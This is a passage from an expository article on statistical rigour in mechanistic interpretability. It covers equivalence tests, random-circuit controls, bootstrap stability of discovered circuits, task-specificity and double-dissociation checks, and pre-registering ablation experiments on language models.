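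Their failures are therefore more trustworthy than their passes. The induction circuit's pass on independence most needs checking, because its dataset had only 40 text sequences. Its HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed, and the greater-than circuit failed with an HSIC that rounds to zero. Raw HSIC values are not strictly comparable between tasks, but a smaller measured association clearly doesn't explain the pass.

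The independence test has the opposite problem with large samples. It has no tolerance, so with enough prompts, any association between the two scores, however slight, will lead to rejection. A circuit from a trained model that captured nearly everything relevant would still fail the test if the complement retained a trace of information about which prompts are hard.

The minimality test also favours the circuit, because it treats each edge as necessary until the data show otherwise. The Bonferroni correction adds to this advantage by requiring stronger evidence against any single edge when the circuit has more edges. The correction's effect is probably small with thousands of reference edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits failed the test despite it.

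What statisticians usually call an equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, explains that a non-significant result can't show that an effect is absent, because the study may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test therefore makes a meaningful difference the null hypothesis. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter in each direction, runs two one-sided tests, and may claim equivalence only if the data reject both differences. For a circuit with a tolerance of 0.1, the data would have to rule out both a true share of 40% or less and one of 60% or more.

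| Prompts on which the circuit outscores the model | Test as Shi and colleagues built it | Test with the burden reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | Pass | Not shown to be equivalent |
| 13 of 20 | Pass | Not shown to be equivalent |
| 500 of 1,000 | Pass | Pass |
| 650 of 1,000 | Fail | Not shown to be equivalent |

With the burden of proof reversed, even a 10–10 split isn't enough to pass, because a circuit whose true share was 60% would win 10 or fewer of 20 prompts about a quarter of the time. A circuit that truly wins half the time would need a little over 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. Tighter tolerances require more data. In Lakens's figures for comparing two groups, ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 70 observations per group, and ruling out a tenth of one takes 1,713. Circuit researchers can get more data more easily than psychologists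 can, since generating extra prompts for templated tasks such as IOI takes almost no effort.

The reversed test also depends heavily on the tolerance. *Replication of null results*, a study of how to judge replications of findings of no effect, calls specifying the tolerance the main challenge. Choosing it after seeing the data would defeat the purpose of the test. The independence test would be harder to reverse than the equivalence test, because researchers would first have to decide how small an HSIC must be to count as negligible.

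Researchers who rely on a null result can at least report the smallest effect their test was likely to detect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from rare words work better on rare words than on common ones. They found no reliable advantage, but reported that their test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and confirmed that their procedure could tell the two apart.

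### What the random circuits should be

Beating random circuits of the same size is weak evidence for a circuit if the random ones can hardly do anything. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a Qwen model learns a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. On one set of labels, the intact model preferred the right label by a margin of 0.55. With resample ablation, keeping only the circuit's heads lowered the margin by 0.28, keeping a random set of about the same size from the same layers lowered it by 0.65, and keeping no heads lowered it by 0.69. Beating the random set was therefore only slightly harder than beating an empty circuit. In another of the study's comparisons, the random set and the empty one did no worse than the circuit.

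Using larger random circuits improves the test only somewhat. A random circuit that lacks a tenth of the model's edges has probably lost something necessary for the task, so it may do badly for reasons that have little to do with the candidate's quality. This limits what can be concluded from the IOI circuit's success against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues therefore also plotted how often a random circuit of each size contained the whole candidate. If the candidate were exactly what the model uses, random circuits should match its performance about as often as they contain it. These two rates corresponded more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although the two circuits had looked alike in the sufficiency test.

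Removing a candidate circuit can also give misleading results. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, removing the candidate did more damage than removing every edge in the model, which makes no sense if damage measures how much of the mechanism is gone. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced the missing values with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros. It may be because damage was measured as distance from the model's normal score. With every edge removed, the model scores the names equally, but when only the circuit is removed, the remaining components might score the wrong name higher, which would put the result further from normal. Shi and colleagues conclude that removal alone is not enough to assess a circuit.

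The comparison also favors the candidate circuit because a researcher searched for it. An automated method that picks the best of thousands of possible circuits will usually return one that beats 90% of random circuits on the prompts used for the search, even if all the circuits it considered were poor. Testing on new prompts, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did, removes the part of this advantage that came from chance features of the original prompts, but it doesn't show whether the method would have found an equally impressive circuit in a network with no relevant mechanism.

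*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomising a network's weights, running the whole analysis on it, and checking whether an explanation still comes out. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. The paper cites work in which circuit discovery and other methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. It describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing version of the practice it proposes, and recommends that researchers choose from a wider range of null models, including networks with only some layers randomised and partly trained versions of the same network.

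Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 5%, because the smallest p-value that B networks can produce is 1/(B + 1). Beating all 20 shows that the result is not typical of a random network. The sufficiency test needs at least 29 random circuits because it must meet a stricter standard, showing that the candidate beats at least 90% of the alternatives.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians of their own field, found no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It also calls for methods that correct for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of neurons. Without a correction, screening 10,000 neurons at the 5% level would produce about 500 false discoveries if none of the neurons mattered.

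### How much the circuit depends on the data

All five tests take the circuit as given, so a small p-value doesn't reflect the chance that a second sample of prompts would have led the researchers to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how often this happens. The paper uses edge attribution patching, a family of methods that use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, instead of running every patch, and then keep the highest-scoring edges. It applies these methods to IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

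For each combination of model and task they drew 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which means picking prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. They then ran the whole discovery procedure again on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

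J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. The mean was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means they share about 72% of their edges. Scores varied widely across models and tasks. GPT-2 small produced the same agreement circuit every time (1.00) and fairly similar IOI circuits (0.67), while the two Llama models scored only 0.39 and 0.34 on IOI. Drawing new prompts from the same generator gave a higher mean (0.790), as did paraphrasing the existing prompts (0.799).

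Part of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed each edge's effect exactly, it varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The gradient-based estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of only about 5% in an edge's average effect. Because the final step either keeps or drops each edge, an uncertainty this small changes the circuit only when many edges lie close to the cut-off.

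The researchers' choice of settings also had a large effect on which edges were included in a circuit. Across 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small with different combinations of settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, and only a handful of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

The low Llama scores may partly reflect poor circuits. The resampled IOI circuits in those models gave a different output from the full model on about two thirds of prompts, so the method's failure to settle on one circuit is not very surprising. Many circuits were also tiny. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits found under different settings had between 3 and 12 edges, and two six-edge circuits that share five edges score only 0.71. Because the index treats all edges alike, it could hide a stable core among edges that vary, as Méloux and colleagues point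 out. They also examined only one family of discovery methods, whereas most of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested had been found by hand. The figures show that a circuit from a single run of such a method needs a stability check, but they don't show that the IOI circuit itself would have been different.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap tables, only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small meets this standard. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes the same index in its standard evaluation, but its estimate is rough because it uses three resamples and so averages only three pairs.

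Other researchers build stability into the discovery step. *Certified Circuits* repeatedly deletes random prompts from the dataset, reruns the discovery method, and leaves out any component whose place in the circuit keeps changing. It guarantees that its decisions about the remaining components would survive a limited number of changes to the dataset. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the settings instead. Only 2.5% of the edges it considered (625) appeared under all 25 configurations. Those edges averaged about 70 times the estimated influence of edges that appeared only once, but the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the measured effect of ablating it was only 0.29. An edge that appears in every run may still have little effect on the model's output, so stability can't replace the intervention tests.

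## Checking that the effect is specific to the capability

A set of components can be stable and outperform random circuits without being specific to the capability it is named after. When ablating a component lowers the score on the target task, the component may contribute to nearly every task, or the ablation may have broken the model.

One attention head in Llama 3.1 8B, L1H29, illustrates both problems. Without it, the model's average score falls by 81 percentage points on two maths tests, but also by 63 points on programming tests and 38 on a set of general benchmarks, so the drop in maths scores doesn't show that the head does the maths. The model often repeats a single sentence of its working on maths word problems, and it answers every question in one programming test with the same function for detecting prime numbers. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* compares components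 like this to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process.

A third possibility is that the ablation removed something other than the intended head. Before a layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, it mixes them together by multiplying them by a matrix (the output projection). Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that a natural way to code "zero out head h" deletes a slice of the vector after this mixing, which removes parts of many heads' outputs. On a copying task, the faulty version's importance scores barely correlated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

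### Finding heads by random knock-outs

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, ICML, 2026) makes one of the broadest recent claims of specificity. It reports that small sets of attention heads are necessary for maths, coding, swearing and rhyming, and that removing a set mostly doesn't affect unrelated tasks. The study covered six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

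Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. A search that repeatedly finds and removes the head whose loss does the most damage, until five are gone, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues used 100 evaluations for maths, using compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a mostly zero signal from few measurements.

1. They set the outputs of about 2% of the heads (roughly 20) to zero at random and scored the model on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.
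2. They repeated this with other random choices until they had 100 scores, switching each head off about equally often.
3. They fitted a regression that explains the scores by which heads were off.
4. They took the five heads with the most negative coefficients, ablated them together and tested the model on full benchmarks.

The regression is

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where y is the list of scores, β₀ the model's normal score, Φ a table of ones and zeros recording which heads were off in each run, x the effect of removing each head, and ε everything else. With 100 scores and 1,024 unknown effects, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. A method called the Lasso chooses one by minimising

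(1/2M)‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where M is the number of runs. The first term penalises a poor fit. The second penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

This method works if only a few heads matter and their effects are additive, meaning that the damage from removing several heads is about the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Self-repair violates additivity, because much of the damage appears only when a head and its backup are both off. Here each head was off in about two of the 100 runs, so the chance that a particular pair was off together in at least one run was about 4%. The method can find heads that matter individually, but a head's absence from the list is little evidence that it does nothing.

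Bair and colleagues treat interactions between heads as noise and justify this by the results. In one comparison, removing their five heads lowered the model's GSM8K score by 48 points, while removing the five found by the exhaustive search lowered it by 55. The lists of heads were less reliable, and on average only a third of the top five matched those from a search that tested every head once. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the drop, and removing just those two lowers the score by 35 points.

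### Unrelated tasks

Removing five maths heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22.8 points in the smallest Llama model and by 60.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 60%". The average over four general benchmarks (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU) fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Results for code were more mixed. Accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell by 6.9 to 49.0 points, and the general average fell by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

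For Llama 3.1 8B, the maths heads can be compared with five random heads and with L1H29. "Maths" is the average score on GSM8K and Arithmetic, which tests bare calculations.

| Heads removed | Change in maths (points) | Change in general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Five maths heads | −50.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| L1H29 alone | −81.3 | −37.9 |

The maths heads cost the general benchmarks no more than random heads did, which is good evidence that removing them doesn't break the model.

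Bair and colleagues call L1H29 and eleven similar heads in five of the models universal heads. All are in the first two layers, and removing nearly any of them damages performance on maths, code and general benchmarks together. The search sometimes returned these heads, and the researchers filtered them out before measuring specificity. Their results therefore support the claim that some heads matter much more for maths than for the general benchmarks, but not the claim that the heads that matter most for maths are specific to it, which is false in Llama 3.1 8B. "Universal" is a little too strong, since removing L1H29 left the average for swearing and rhyming almost unchanged.

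The authors describe the task-specific heads as necessary but not sufficient. The heads are necessary only in the weaker sense, because in one run Llama 3.1 8B still answered 30.1% of GSM8K questions correctly without its five maths heads, down from 78.5%, and these questions are hard to get right by guessing. The evidence against sufficiency comes from preliminary experiments in which the model did poorly with the task-specific heads on and most others off. But losing L1H29 alone wrecks the model's answers, so almost any set of five heads would fail that test.

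The choice of unrelated task affects what the comparison can show. All four general benchmarks are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K and the coding tests require the model to write out an answer. Disabling a head that the model needs for any long answer would therefore lower scores on GSM8K and the coding tests but not on the general benchmarks. This can't explain the maths result, because disabling the heads found with GSM8K also lowers the score on Arithmetic by 60.2 points, and Arithmetic is scored as multiple choice. For code, the general average can't rule out this explanation.

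A component that handles a task's format can be mistaken for one that implements the capability. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smallest Llama models, Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head could reduce WMDP accuracy to about chance. Accuracy on MMLU, which has a very similar structure, also fell to about chance, while the average of the other three general benchmarks held up. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head serves the question format, so testing on WMDP alone could have been misleading. The most informative control task has the same format as the target and about the same difficulty, but does not need the capability.

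The model must also perform well enough on the control task for its accuracy to fall. One of Huang's control tasks was arithmetic on which the model scored 0.0%, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers, and accuracy won't reflect the loss. Measuring the probability of the right answer avoids much of this problem. Even with the ablation done correctly, Huang's evidence for task specificity in GPT-2 was suggestive at best (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger repeat planned in advance (p = 0.274).

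### Matched random components

The random heads in the table came from only one model, and Bair and colleagues don't describe matching them to the maths heads by layer. Removing the random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points and scores on the four general benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Performance on GSM8K may therefore be more fragile than performance on the general benchmarks, although this would explain only a small part of the 40.6-point average drop from removing the maths heads.

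A stricter control matches the tested components in number, type and layer. Wang (2026) used this control in the preprint *The Communication Map of a Transformer* to study induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up its earlier occurrence. Wang used GPT-2 small's weights to work out which heads are well placed to pass information to each other, and sorted them into five communities. One community, of 30 heads, contained all five of the model's induction heads.

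To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The induction gain is the average prediction loss on the first block minus the average on the second, so a model that can't copy has a gain of about zero. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages destroyed 94.7% of the gain. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%. Fixing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, which means that much of the remaining effect depended on heads that have little effect when removed one at a time.

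The control rules out that losing any 30 heads from those layers stops the model from copying, but it doesn't show that the community is specific to copying. The community includes two of the three Name Movers from the IOI circuit, so removing it may well impair IOI too. Wang also tracked the average loss on ordinary text to detect general damage, but that average could hide damage to one other narrow capability.

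A random control sometimes undermines the result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, another single-author preprint, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether models that explain an answer reuse the computation that produced it. The prompts contained a hint naming a wrong option. In early work on 35 questions, using a different kind of hint from the main study, the top 24 of 476 components in Qwen3 1.7B recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components matched by layer and type. When Eftekharizadeh rescored the effect over the full sequence of tokens, the ratio fell to 1.28. A single random component then reproduced 104% of the full effect, so recovering the whole effect under that scoring is not evidence that a component is related to the hint.

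A random control can also be too weak a comparison. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the model's activations that predicts which option the hint named. In one model, editing the activations along this direction changed the explanation more than editing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels had 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from the fitting procedure rather than from information about the hint, and the random control alone would not have revealed this.

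### Reworded and near-miss prompts

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "mechanistic unit tests" that add two kinds of prompt to the controls above. Rewritten prompts change the wording but still require the capability. Matched negatives look similar but don't require it. Interventions on the proposed mechanism should have an effect on the rewritten prompts but not on the matched negatives.

One example is the claim that certain heads add numbers. "What is 47 plus 36?" and "Anna has 47 stamps and buys 36 more" are rewordings of the same problem. "Copy out this expression: 47 + 36" is a near miss, because it contains the same numbers but requires no addition.

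Bair and colleagues' maths heads do well on a demanding version of the first check. Intervening on heads found with GSM8K also lowered scores on Arithmetic, and intervening on heads found with Arithmetic lowered GSM8K scores by 37.2 points and the general average by only 0.16. Intervening on heads found with MBPP also lowered scores on HumanEval, another coding test, by 15.9 points.

Tasks that resemble arithmetic but require no calculation would be more revealing than general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified L16H21 and L15H13 as arithmetic heads, and that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. Ablating heads that only fetch numbers would produce much the same results, because the model would fail at word problems and bare calculations but could still answer most questions in the general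 benchmarks. If ablating the two heads also stopped the model from copying "47 + 36", the claim that they do maths would need narrowing to a claim that they retrieve numbers.

In a small pilot on distilgpt2, *When Circuits Are Too Broad* found that evidence from the target task alone could hide failures involving particular words and negation. The paper also recommends plotting the effect on the target against the damage to other tasks as the intervention gets stronger. Reporting only one strength could hide that another intervention achieves the same effect with less damage.

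### Double dissociation

A larger drop on the target than on a control task may just mean that the target is more fragile. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with brain injuries, and they usually look for a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines this as a pattern in which damage to area A impairs one function and spares another, while damage to area B does the reverse. The standard example is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

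*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a proof that, applied to ablation, shows general damage can't explain this pattern, however fragile either task is. Suppose that ablations only affect the model's general condition, p, and that neither the maths score nor the coding score ever falls when p rises. If the maths score is lower after ablating A than after ablating B, p must be lower after A. If the coding score is higher after ablating A than after ablating B, p must be higher after A. But p can't be both lower and higher after A than after B.

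In their main results, Bair and colleagues compare each target task with the same general average, which gives a series of single dissociations. Showing a double dissociation would require comparisons between target tasks, such as measuring how the maths heads affect coding and how the coding heads affect maths.

*The Neuroscience Lens* extends the idea to a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. If the circuits are specific, the large effects lie on the diagonal, which pairs each circuit with its own task. A row of uniformly large effects indicates a bottleneck. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more detailed prediction about the cells off the diagonal. If the model organises reasoning in modules, disrupting the neurons critical for one task should harm other tasks in the same domain more than tasks in different domains.

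Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this kind of comparison for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component by its estimated effect and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks, using 200 new prompts for each. The specificity gap for task A is

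gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

where Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit. A gap of zero means that another task's circuit does as much damage as A's own.

They did this for whole heads and MLPs and again for individual neurons. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG (a version of edge attribution patching) and relevance patching (RelP).

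| | Heads and MLPs (EAP-IG / RelP) | Neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts, and for most tasks ablating one did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. They would therefore have passed a matched random control, even though they were hardly specific to their tasks. The neuron circuits were specific on average, except in IOI, where ablating the circuit did not change accuracy. However, they shared few neurons across prompts.

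The two studies removed different components, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with Bair and colleagues' results. Bair and colleagues removed five attention heads after excluding the universal ones. Li and Subramani's circuits were larger and included many whole MLPs, which every task is likely to need. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs. Addition also showed the clearest sign of specificity. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components found only in the addition circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

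The choice of method could affect which components end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Some of the low specificity may therefore come from EAP-IG's tendency to select the same MLPs regardless of the task. A small gap could also be a floor effect, since two ablations that reduce accuracy to zero will look equally damaging.

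Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that the model has a separate module for each capability. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that this inference is traditionally thought to assume that the mind is modular, which is disputed. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, double dissociations can also arise without separable components in connectionist networks, which distribute processing over many simple units. Transformers are networks of this general kind, so the objection applies to them. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* describes a psychological model of memory that reproduced a double dissociation between verbal and visuo-spatial tasks, although it had no separate modules for them. A double dissociation rules out a single kind of general damage as the full explanation, but it leaves several kinds of distributed organisation possible.

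### When removing heads improves the task

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They used three models with about 3 billion parameters each and four tasks. For each model and task, they tested every head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all combinations of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on questions they had not used in the search.

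Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5% on Arithmetic, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 68.0% to 74.3%. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points, and some of these may be noise. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP amounts to about eight problems. But if removal made no difference and the 12 cases were independent, the chance of all 12 improving would be less than one in 4,000.

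A drop in accuracy after ablating a head doesn't by itself show that the head implements arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a rise would presumably show that the head implements wrong arithmetic, when it more likely does something useful for other inputs that interferes with arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues show how training could produce such a head, using a small attention model that learns two tasks. Both tasks include an input U, which is 1 or −1 at random. The right answer includes a × U in task B but doesn't depend on U in task A. The model handles each input separately, so it can't adjust its use of U to the task, and the best compromise is to add (a/2) × U in both. This gives an average squared error of a²/4 on each task.

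Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training concentrates the use of U in particular heads. Removing U's contribution cuts the error on task A from a²/4 to zero but raises the error on task B from a²/4 to a². The head does the same thing on both tasks, but it would look like a defect to someone who tested only task A and essential to someone who tested only task B. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains the gains in the real models, and they acknowledge that ablation doesn't show what the removed heads compute. The same limit applies to the drops that Bair and colleagues found.

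Removing heads can improve a model's predictions as well as worsen them, so comparisons with random components should consider the direction of an effect as well as its size. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tested a group of heads in OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The effect of ablating the group was 5.64 standard deviations away from that of random ablations, but the ablation improved the model's predictions instead of worsening them. The paper counts this as evidence against the proposed circuit, which is right if the claim is that the model relies on those heads for good predictions on those inputs. The result would not be evidence against a claim that the heads suppress the right answer, as the Negative Name Movers do in the IOI circuit.

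## Fixing the pass mark before seeing the results

A researcher who words a claim after seeing the ablation results can always choose wording that fits those results. Pre-registration prevents this by requiring the researcher to publicly record the prediction, the test and the pass mark before the results exist. Several interpretability papers from 2026 call their tests pre-registered, but they differ a good deal in what they fixed in advance and who could check it.

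### A complete registration

A researcher who fixes only the pass mark can still make it easier to reach by changing the prompts or the ablation. So before seeing the results, the researcher also has to write down the components, the inputs, the ablation and the metric, along with what they will conclude from each possible outcome.

Suppose a researcher has searched a small open model and suspects that one attention head, L12H5, is necessary for adding two-digit numbers. A registration could look like the following example, in which the head and the figures are invented.

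| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | L12H5 is necessary for adding two-digit numbers written as digits. "Necessary" means that without the head the model gets more of these sums wrong than right. |
| Component | Head L12H5 alone, in a named version of the model |
| Inputs | 400 prompts such as "47 + 36 =". A published script draws the number pairs at random, leaves out pairs used in the search, and keeps only pairs that the intact model can both add and copy correctly. |
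| Ablation | Resample ablation at every token position, using the head's output on another addition prompt with different numbers. The script fixes which prompt supplies the replacement. |
| Metric | Percentage of the 400 sums that the model gets wrong after the ablation |
| Pass mark | At least 55% wrong |
| Near-miss control | The same ablation on "Copy out: 47 + 36", with the same 400 pairs |
| Positive control | The same ablation on every head in the model at once, which should make at least 90% of the sums wrong |

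The researcher then commits to a reading of each outcome.

- If at least 55% of the sums are wrong and fewer than 10% of the copies are, the claim passes for prompts of this form.
- If at least 55% of the sums are wrong but so are 10% or more of the copies, the head is necessary for these sums, but the researcher will not call it an addition head.
- If 45% of the sums or fewer are wrong, the claim fails. The paper will report the failure even if it goes on to propose that the head contributes to addition.
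- If the figure falls between 45% and 55%, the result is unclear. The researcher will repeat the test once, with 1,600 new prompts and limits of 47.5% and 52.5%.
- If the positive control fails, there is no verdict, because the intervention is not doing what it should.

The pass mark is 55% rather than 50% to allow for sampling error. If the true error rate without the head were exactly 50%, a sample of 400 prompts would reach 55% only about one time in 40. A head would fail this test if other parts of the model compensated for its removal (self-repair). That is the correct result, because the claim is that the model can't do the task without the head.

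Some researchers have already registered more than two possible outcomes. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of the intermediate values that models compute on the way to an answer, required a gain of 8.25 percentage points on one set of maths problems. The gain was 6.4 points, and the paper lists the result as unclear. It lists another registered test as unscorable because a sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Before extending its pilot from 40 neurons to 400, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of written descriptions of what neurons do, wrote out three possible outcomes and ruled out excluding any neurons afterwards.

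### Why the ablation must be named

Of all the entries in the table, the ablation is probably the easiest to leave vague. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any ablation of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model (into layers, heads or neurons, for example);
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections;
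- what to replace it with;
- at which token positions;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

They compared seven earlier papers, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left intact some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, the score rose well above 100%. In a forum post with the same title, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they put the average at close to 150%. Ablating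 at every token position, instead of only the positions the circuit specifies, lowered the score. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation also lowered it, although that difference was not statistically significant when they ablated connections.

The result also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher percentages on the real data. Those percentages varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands, so an average near 100% can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

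The two other circuits they retested were just as sensitive. One, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. It did the task with mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero with resample ablation. A resampled activation comes from a prompt about a different athlete and pushes the model towards that athlete's sport, whereas an average activation doesn't push it towards any particular sport. The researchers who found this circuit were looking for the place where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete mechanism, so this result does not refute their claim. If they had registered a claim that the circuit is sufficient and specified resample ablation as the test, the result would have refuted it.

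Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method partly determines the task. Their clearest example is the compiled Tracr model that computes the proportion of tokens that are an "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information and zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that rely on resampling, but they scored them against the correct circuit for zero ablation and found that they missed parts of it. All three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly when they were scored against the correct circuit for resampling and two of them were adapted to work on connections.

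The same problem could affect the invented claim about L12H5. If the head's job were to signal "add", resampling from other addition prompts would hardly change its output, and the claim would fail whether or not the model needed the head. For some claims, even a clearly worded question doesn't have one correct ablation, although a reader of the forum post suggested that it usually does, and the reply was that this was the intended point. Miller and colleagues say that there is often no clearly correct choice between averaging and resampling. In those cases, the registration can specify both and how to interpret a disagreement between them.

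### Where the number comes from

One objection to pass marks is that they are arbitrary. Nobody has shown that a circuit explains a behaviour at 80% faithfulness but not at 79%. The field also has no standard scale. *High-Dimensional Statistics* suggests that statisticians could define one by analogy with R², the share of variation that a regression explains.

For now, researchers often judge a score against earlier papers. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied how models read sentences that are ambiguous at first. It reports faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23 for two of its circuits, and describes scores of about 0.20 as on par with those in a previous study. That is a fair comparison between methods, but it only shows that both circuits leave out a great deal. A pass mark for faithfulness also needs an upper limit. A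 circuit in a smaller model scored 3.48, which would pass a minimum of 0.8 even though the circuit's logit difference was more than three times the model's.

It is better to base the pass mark on the claim itself. In the invented example, 50% comes from reading "necessary" as "wrong more often than right". Anyone who thinks this is too lenient can object before the test, when the disagreement will be about what the word means rather than whether to accept a result.

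A positive control can show whether a pass mark is reachable. *What Survives Control Calibration* tested a fixed rule for accepting claims that a network computes with certain abstract variables. No type of explanation passed, and neither did a correct one that the researcher had planted in one of the test settings. The paper therefore concludes that the rule is not yet a satisfactory standard. Without the planted explanation, the results would have looked like evidence against every explanation examined. It would have been better to try the rule on a network with a known mechanism before settling on it.

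Researchers also need to justify their sample size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proposes running a pilot to estimate how hard it is to tell the claimed mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would falsify the claim. Researchers can use that estimate to predict how much data they will need to reach a verdict, then register that amount along with the claim, as the organisers of clinical trials do.

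### What researchers have registered so far

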